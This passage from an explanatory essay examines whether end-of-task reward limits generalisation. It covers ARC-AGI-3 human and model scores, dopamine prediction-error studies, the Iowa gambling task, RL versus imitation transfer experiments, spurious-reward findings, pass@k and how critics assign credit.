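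ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports sessions with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. The human figure, h, is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, participants finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried one game, bp35, finished it. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than most of the people in the study.

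In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player who completes only the first level of a five-level game, at human speed, gets 6.7% for that game, so even the best model was achieving almost nothing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, then 99.95% for GPT-6 in September.

The highest scores depend on how the tester connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard scores for November's models in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

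| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize does not label the setup behind the 97.7% in its results list, but the gap between that score and Fable's standard score implies that it was the adapted one.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had learned a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Astra's notes recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next, in a compact code it made up as it played. EMPA had kept the same kind of information,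 but Astra's designers had not written these games' rules into it.

Sutskever's claim that people generalise better matched ARC-AGI-3 scores until the summer of 2026, but no longer does. The test is still narrow. Its games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The number of actions is also only one measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus small bonuses.

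A model has also outperformed people on one measure of efficiency in research, a more open-ended kind of task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts eight problems in AI research. Each participant chose experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. However, the model and the experts already knew the field, so the result is more about skill at choosing experiments than about adapting to something unfamiliar.

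### Why these comparisons don't isolate the reward

We cannot tell from these results what the reward signal contributed. OpenAI has not published the training recipes for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so outsiders do not know how much of the jump from 7.78% to nearly 100% came from new rewards, more varied tasks, a larger model or better pretraining. They also cannot be sure how unfamiliar the games were. The ARC Prize team found that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the earlier ARC tests without being given it, which strongly suggests that its training included those tests. A company could also generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them.

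The setup alone can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another with the same parameters, and so the same history of rewards. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a larger change, a system called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% with the ordinary setup. Part of the gain came from rerunning games that had gone badly and keeping the better score, but the researchers never retrained the model.

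Setups developed on a few games may fail to generalise to others. The ARC Prize team paid researchers to develop setups using three public games, then tested them on the other games. One setup raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Human participants have had decades of practice with objects, space and puzzles made by other people, and researchers cannot repeat their childhoods with a different reward. Studies of people can still show what kinds of signal the brain uses.

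### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-understood of these signals involves dopamine, a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of these cells in monkeys with the error that trains a value function in temporal difference learning:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

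The last two terms are the change in predicted future reward. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After enough repetitions, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error of +1 now comes at the light. The juice then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. The cells followed this pattern, firing at the juice early in training and at the light later on, and falling below their usual rate when expected juice failed to arrive.

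*A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg et al., 2013) showed that the dopamine signal can drive learning. Rats that already expect sugar water after one cue normally learn little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the sugar water doesn't surprise them. When the experimenters artificially activated the dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the second cue as well. *Human Substantia Nigra Neurons Encode Unexpected Financial Rewards* (Zaghloul et al., 2009) reported recordings made during brain surgery in people, whose substantia nigra cells responded differently to unexpected wins and losses in a card game.

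Neuroscientists still argue about the exact calculation. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) found patterns in mice that they think better fit a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause.

If the standard account is right, people get a learning signal before a task is over, as Sutskever supposes. But the account is much less helpful in explaining why people generalise well. DDQN trains on an error of the same form, yet it learned far more slowly than people. Rats and monkeys also have the signal but lack the human ability to pick up new games. The formula also does not specify what counts as a reward, though evolution presumably determined part of that.

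### Goals that people set themselves

People can also decide for themselves what counts as success. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to invent single-player games with a score in a simulated room full of toys. They translated each game into a short program that calculates the score from a record of someone's play. For a game of throwing balls into a bin, such a program would check that the player threw the ball and that it ended up inside, then award a point.

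The programs are ordinary reward functions, except that the player wrote them. They can combine conditions, require events in a set order and give credit before the game ends. Davidson and colleagues also built a system that generates new programs of this kind. When its games resembled the types people had invented, human judges could not tell them from human-made games.

Self-made goals might help with unfamiliar tasks, because a player who guesses that a key matters can count reaching it as a success before the door opens. Most of Dubey's players behaved this way. But their guess depended on knowing what keys are for, and it mostly disappeared when plain blocks replaced the objects. Davidson and colleagues studied what goals people invent but did not measure whether inventing them improves learning on other tasks.

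### Emotion as a value function

The idea that emotion acts as a value function rests largely on evidence from people with brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged by surgery for a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion, could spend hours on trivial choices and made ruinous financial decisions. Sutskever told Patel about a case of this kind to suggest that people use emotions to judge which options are worth pursuing.

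Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player draws cards from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay $50 a card, and ten cards gain $250 overall. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tend to stay with the bad ones.

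In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) also measured players' sweating, a sign of emotional arousal, and periodically stopped the game to ask what they understood. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to reach for one, before they could explain why. The patients never showed this warning reaction, and some chose the bad decks even after working out which they were. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily feelings from past outcomes steer a decision before conscious reasoning does. In reinforcement learning terms, the sweating would reflect a low predicted value.

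In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the task with healthy players and asked much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices, and they identified the best strategy more reliably in their answers than in their play. The original questions had been too vague to detect this knowledge. If players already know which decks are better, the experiment gives no reason to think that an unconscious feeling guided their choices before conscious knowledge did.

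They also offered a different explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks look better at first because they pay twice as much and the penalties come later, so a good player has to drop an early preference. Patients with ventromedial damage have difficulty doing this in other tasks. Fellows and Farah (2005) tested the explanation in *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans* by rearranging the cards so that the penalties came early. The patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players.

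Elliot's difficulties are still real despite Maia and McClelland's criticism, and a failure to revise an outdated preference could still be a fault in something like a value function. But the evidence that emotion supplies that function is much weaker than one patient's story suggests. The gambling task also uses the same four decks throughout, so it can show how people learn the value of familiar options but not whether their sense of value carries over to new ones.

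## What carries over from training on end-of-task reward

Researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and test each copy on tasks outside its training. This is a cleaner way to study the reward than comparing models with people. Several groups have done this with language models since 2025. Most of them scored only finished attempts, so their results show directly what a model can carry over from end-of-task reward.

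### Reward compared with imitation

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model to imitate example solutions and gives it a signal on every token. In most of the experiments, it carries over to new tasks less well than training on end-of-task reward does, which suggests that a sparse signal is not the cause of poor generalisation.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a version of Meta's Llama model that accepts images. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test instructions included these new values. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets, answering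 with compass directions during training and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. Further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

In each comparison, both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. The figures are success rates in percent on the changed version, except in the rows for direction words, which count correct single steps.

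| What changed after training | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (pictures) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words (pictures) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The paper's title slightly overstates how well reinforcement learning generalises. When the card values changed, reinforcement learning improved performance by only about three points, and most of its lead over imitation training came from imitation making performance worse. The gains from reinforcement learning were much larger when only the pictures changed.

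The gains also depended on written feedback and earlier imitation training. After a wrong answer, the program that checked it returned a written message, and the model could try again. With the same total computation, training improved the score on the new card values by 0.48 points when the model had one check per problem and by 5.99 points when it had ten. Reinforcement learning failed completely unless some imitation training came first, because the original model's responses rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. It also could not rescue a model that had already had too much imitation training.

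Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for transfer between less similar tasks. They tested more than 20 publicly available models that other groups had trained to reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently carried more of their mathematical improvement over to other tasks, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks such as conversation. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and rewarded another for reaching the right answers to the same problems.

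| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Conversation, common sense and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Most of the improvement in reasoning outside mathematics comes from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after training with reward and to 68.6 after training by imitation. Such a large jump after training on mathematics suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. The other three tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, give a more believable estimate of how much reasoning carried over. Their average rose by about 9.5 points with reward and by less than one point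 with imitation.

The imitating model also picked up its teacher's habits. When asked for a resignation email, it produced output full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for working through a mathematics problem. In 158 places, it chose a different token from the one the original model ranked first, compared with 14 for the model trained on reward.

These comparisons change both the training method and the data, because the imitating model learns from someone else's text and the rewarded model learns from its own attempts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the generalisation gap in image-reading models to the data each method trains on, and proposes to close it by filtering the examples for imitation.

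### Why reinforcement learning overwrites less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the effect of the reward from the effect of training on a model's own attempts. They trained many copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Models trained with a pass-or-fail reward kept nearly all their scores on unrelated tests, while those that reached the same level on the trained task by imitation lost a good deal.

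The size of the loss depended on how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The researchers measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible answers y:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P favours answers that are rare under Q.

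One experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its new task was to distinguish even from odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20%, "2" 10% and the odd labels a combined 10%. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever correct labels the network already produces, so the odd labels disappear and the others keep their proportions, at about 67%, 22% and 11%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is log(1/0.9), or 0.11. Training the network to imitate examples that label every even digit "2" would be just as accurate on the task, but the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

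Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, a policy-gradient method with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. In the digit experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when they measured it from the original network to the trained one, and 93% when they measured it from the trained network to the original. In the language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

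Reward was not essential for preserving old skills. When the example labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a model trained on reward preserved old skills as well as training on reward did. The four methods compared on the chemistry task differed in whether they trained on the model's own attempts and whether they penalised wrong answers. Training on the model's own attempts protected old skills, and penalties made little difference.

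So the results of Chu and Huan count against the idea that a sparse signal must generalise badly, but they are weaker evidence for end-of-task reward than they first appear. None of these experiments tried a richer reward for the same attempts, which might preserve old skills equally well. *RL's Razor* deals only with forgetting, so it explains how a model can learn mathematics without losing its conversational ability, but not why learning mathematics should improve its programming.

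### Which subjects help which

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured transfer between four subjects. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries in the language SQL. They then tested each specialist on the other three subjects. For each pair they report a lower bound, which the model's true accuracy exceeds with at least 95% confidence:

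$$\hat{R} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the measured accuracy, m is the number of test problems, n is the number of attempts per problem, and δ is the accepted risk of error, 0.05. With 4,096 problems and 64 attempts at each, the bound is 2.4 points below the measured accuracy. A bound slightly below the original model's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell.

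Performance improved over the original model in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test subjects. Training on mathematics improved every other subject, most of all general knowledge, which rose 25.9 points. Training on the other subjects left mathematics about the same or worse, and it fell 4.0 points after training on SQL. General knowledge improved with every kind of training. SQL was the most isolated subject, and no model trained on another subject had a bound above 13% on it.

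Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics teaches broadly useful ways of representing a problem, while training on the other subjects does not teach the symbolic precision that mathematics needs. The grading rules could also explain part of the pattern. In both mathematics and general knowledge, an answer counts only if the model puts it inside a "boxed" command. A model that learns this format from mathematics problems will score higher on general knowledge even if it reasons no better. SQL tasks use different markers and let the model query a database over several turns, so a model trained on another subject may fail them only because it hasn't learned the procedure.

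The models in this comparison were also compressed versions of the ones that learned from reward. Reinforcement learning first produced a specialist, and a much smaller set of adjustments to the original model was then trained to match the specialist's output token by token. These adjustments recovered 84–97% of the specialist's accuracy. For mathematics, they took up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. A file that small can't hold much mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the original model.

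### Changing the prompts and the scorer separately

Changing the subject of training often changes the scorer. Companies usually train models on mathematics with a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one. For open-ended conversation they use a reward model, which scores the whole response according to learned human preferences. Comparing the two kinds of training therefore does not show whether the prompts or the scorer caused any difference in the results.

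Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separately varied what the reward measured and the type of prompt it was applied to. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, with the same optimiser (PPO with a critic) and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or chat requests. Both kinds of scorer gave a single score at the last token of the response, and the reward model never saw a correct answer. All the runs therefore used end-of-task reward and differed only in the scorer and the type of prompt.

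The table gives percentages. MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition maths problems, of which AIME is the harder, and HumanEval tests programming. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model compares the trained model's answers to chat requests with those of a version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the trained model wins.

| Prompts and scorer | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
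|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
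| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics and programming scores hardly depend on which kind of training the model received. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concern mathematics, improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Training on mathematics with a verifier added 24.4 points on HumanEval, though its prompts contained almost no programming. Small differences between scores mean little, because repeating one configuration with a different random seed moved most scores by up to two points. However, training on mathematics with a verifier gave the highest AIME score, and the verifier runs scored a few points higher than the reward-model runs on a second programming test.

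Conversation scores, by contrast, range from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval. Replacing the verifier with a reward model adds 4.4 points when the prompts are mathematics problems and 12.7 when they come from many subjects. Chat prompts raise the score further. Training with a verifier on more data doesn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3.

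Chat training helps mathematics much more than mathematics training helps chat because of what each reward measures. The verifier used in mathematics training checks only the final answer, so a clear response and a nearly unreadable one get the same reward if their answers match. This reward doesn't teach the model to notice what a person asked for. The reward model used in chat training can penalise both a muddled explanation and a faulty argument, and Yin and colleagues suggest that strong reward models may partly encode correctness. On mathematics problems, reward models have fewer differences to score, since good responses vary little apart from the answer.

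The gains also took different amounts of training. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the MATH500 score had already reached 76.4 and the HumanEval score 83.5. The AlpacaEval score was 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, rose to 46.4 with 3,000 and was still climbing at 5,000. Runs with more prompts also trained for longer, so these results don't separate the effect of more data from that of more computation. The mathematical and programming skills seem to have been present already and to have needed little training to appear, while good conversation seems to have needed more.

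Some of the early improvement certainly came from the model learning to end its responses. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics with a verifier, only 3.2% did, which must have helped its conversation score. But better formatting does not explain the mathematics gains. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to around 20%, while correct reasoning in the wrong format accounted for less than 2% of answers even at the start.

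The model that scored 61.2 was both trained and tested on chat requests, so its score is not evidence of transfer. The judge was also a language model, and it might favour the same responses as the reward model. A second judge, from Google's Gemini family, gave much lower scores but the same ranking, with 21.9 for the chat-trained model and 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat-trained model also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

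A larger Qwen model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With a small Llama model, the mathematics gains nearly disappeared. The model started at 43.6 on MATH500 and finished between 42.6 and 47.8, depending on the run. Chat training still raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 35.1, while the verifier runs reached only about 23. The scorer's effect on conversation holds across both families, but the large incidental improvement in mathematics may be specific to Qwen.

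When the two scorers were combined, their order mattered. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, better than either stage alone. The AlpacaEval score was only 48.8, so the combination still involved a trade-off.

Yin's results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that training on other subjects barely improved mathematics. The two studies used different models, scorers and problems, and Zhu's mathematics set extends to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On AIME, the hardest mathematics test in Yin's study, training on mathematics helped most. Perhaps general training is enough to bring out ordinary mathematical skill, but harder problems need specific practice. All of Yin's tests involved single, fairly short responses without extended reasoning, so they do not show what transfers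 in long tasks where an agent takes many actions.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a score for general quality can improve mathematics as much as a score for correctness, the content of the reward may not matter very much. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by making the reward useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already specialised in mathematics, and gave it rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The first version of their paper reports these gains on MATH-500, the same test as Yin's MATH500:

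| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that most of the model's own attempts gave | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

It seems impossible for a random reward to teach anything. A coin toss favours good and bad attempts equally, so the updates ought to cancel out. Shao and colleagues found that they don't cancel completely because of a safety device in the training algorithm. PPO and GRPO limit how far one round of training can change the policy. For each token, they compute the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximise the average of

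$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%. One that starts at 90% would reach it at 108%, so in practice nothing stops it. The limit on decreases is a fifth for both tokens. Over many random updates, the model therefore drifts towards what it already does most often.

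Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share of responses that did this from 65% to over 90%. If such responses are more often correct, making them more common raises the score. Llama3 and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing from the same rewards, presumably because they lacked a habit that was both common and useful.

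Other researchers soon offered less favourable explanations for the gains from random rewards, including that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites an experiment that showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The random-reward gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and found that random and wrong rewards either did little for Llama or harmed it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of the Qwen models and attributes the gains to training that activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

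The starting scores were also too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that used the model's own confidence as the reward. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or standard evaluations had found. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one did under proper testing. In those cases, a better prompt or better sampling settings would have produced the same improvement without training.

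Contamination and bad baselines do not seem to explain all the gains from spurious rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that these rewards can help even when the model has not seen the test. They found that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone does not improve its answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

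*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but had a string of random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone, without the instruction, had a very different outcome. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the ability must have come from earlier training, and the instruction was enough to bring it out. This also shows that the effect depends on a model's stage of training as well as its family.

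A rise in a test score after training on reward is therefore poor evidence that the reward taught the skill. The same caution applies to transfer. Yin's mathematics and programming gains barely depended on the prompts or the scorer, as one would expect if almost any training brought out existing skills in a Qwen model. The study did not include a run with random rewards, which would have tested this. The conversation scores are better evidence that the content of a reward matters, because they changed with the scorer in both Qwen and Llama. Wrong rewards can also spread bad behaviour to other situations.

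### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training on verifiable rewards ever takes a model beyond what it could already do. A model's average score cannot answer this, because it rises in the same way if the model learns something new or becomes more reliable at something it could do occasionally. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once is

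$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and reduces the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original 16%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model's average rises only to 50%, because it never solves the second problem, while the original's rises to 96%.

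Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. The original models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is even harder.

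Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Six training algorithms gave similar results, including PPO, which has a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't. Imitating a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning. Together with Shenfeld's experiments, this suggests that reinforcement learning protects a model's old skills by keeping it close to what it already does, which also limits what it can discover. Imitation can add skills the model never had, but may displace some it already has.

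In later tests, Yin and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems, and three of their trained models stayed ahead of the original model at every number of attempts. With 32 attempts, the original solved 33.3% of the problems and the trained models solved 36.7% to 42.2%. But the reversals that Yue and colleagues saw often appeared only after more than 32 attempts. On the 2026 contest alone, the original had caught up with one trained model and passed the other two by 32 attempts, though each contest has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

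*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum, which presents training tasks in a planned order, typically from easy to hard, can take a model beyond its original capacity. Yue and colleagues had limited their conclusion to current methods and called for larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks in which an agent interacts with its environment over many turns.

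A curriculum might help by making a rare end-of-task reward more common. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, so it will almost never receive the reward. If training on easier problems first raises its success on each kind of step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 35% of the time. The dispute is partly about whether to call this a new ability. One could say it isn't new, because the original model could already get each step right some of the time. But in practice nobody could have obtained the whole proof from that model, and its pass@k score with a few hundred attempts would almost certainly have been zero.

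## Value functions and the speed of learning

Training algorithms can use the same end-of-task reward in different ways. PPO trains a critic to estimate how much each action contributed to the result, while GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Sutskever told Patel that an agent can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. In 2026 several groups trained language models with and without critics, and their results partly test his claim.

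### How a critic learns

A language model's critic is usually a copy of the model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of choosing a token. After each token, the critic predicts the reward the finished response will earn. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and a target.

The simplest target is the reward the rollout eventually earns. If an agent standing at the door with the key reaches the goal in six rollouts out of ten, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.6. Each rollout's reward is either 0 or 1, so the target is correct on average but noisy.

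Temporal-difference learning instead uses the next reward plus the critic's next prediction as its target. The gap between this target and the current prediction is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, the same quantity that dopamine cells seem to signal. Once the critic has learned that an open door usually leads to the goal, it can raise its prediction for holding the key as soon as the agent opens the door, without waiting for the rollout to end. This use of predictions in place of future rewards, called bootstrapping, reduces noise, but an error in one prediction can spread to others.

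### Dividing the credit

Suppose that in the key-and-door grid, the critic predicts a 0.2 chance of success at the start, 0.6 once the agent has the key and 0.9 once the door is open. Ignoring discounting, the temporal-difference error for picking up the key is 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The agent can credit that action with 0.4 before the outcome of the rollout is known. A pointless turn at the start leaves the prediction at 0.2, so its error is 0 and it gets no credit.

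PPO normally calculates the advantage with a formula called generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the errors from the present step onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later errors receive. With λ = 0, an action is credited with only its own error. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the prediction made just before the action.

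GRPO has no critic. It makes several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt i, and every action in that attempt gets the same advantage. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes it easier to compare with PPO. If one attempt in five succeeds, the mean is 0.2, so each action in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

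| Action in a successful attempt | Prediction before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turn | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Picking up the key | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opening the door | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.9, reward of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In a failed attempt, the agent might pick up the key and then wander off until time runs out. With λ = 0, picking up the key still gets +0.4 and wandering off gets −0.6. Dr. GRPO gives both actions −0.2.

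These differences matter less over many attempts. An agent that picks up the key succeeds 60% of the time, so Dr. GRPO gives that action an average credit of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4. The pointless turn averages zero. An accurate critic with λ = 0 gives the same credit immediately. For later actions, Dr. GRPO's average credit is higher than the critic's, but by the same amount for every action available in a given state, so the average update still points the same way. In this example, the critic removes noise without changing what the agent eventually learns.

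An inaccurate critic can change the credit an action receives. If the critic wrongly predicts a 0.1 chance of success for an agent holding the key, then with λ = 0 picking up the key gets a credit of −0.1. Training will discourage this useful action until the critic improves, no matter how many rollouts the agent makes. With λ = 1, the credit does not depend on that prediction. A low λ therefore reduces noise but introduces bias, an error that more data does not average away.

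### Why critics fell out of use

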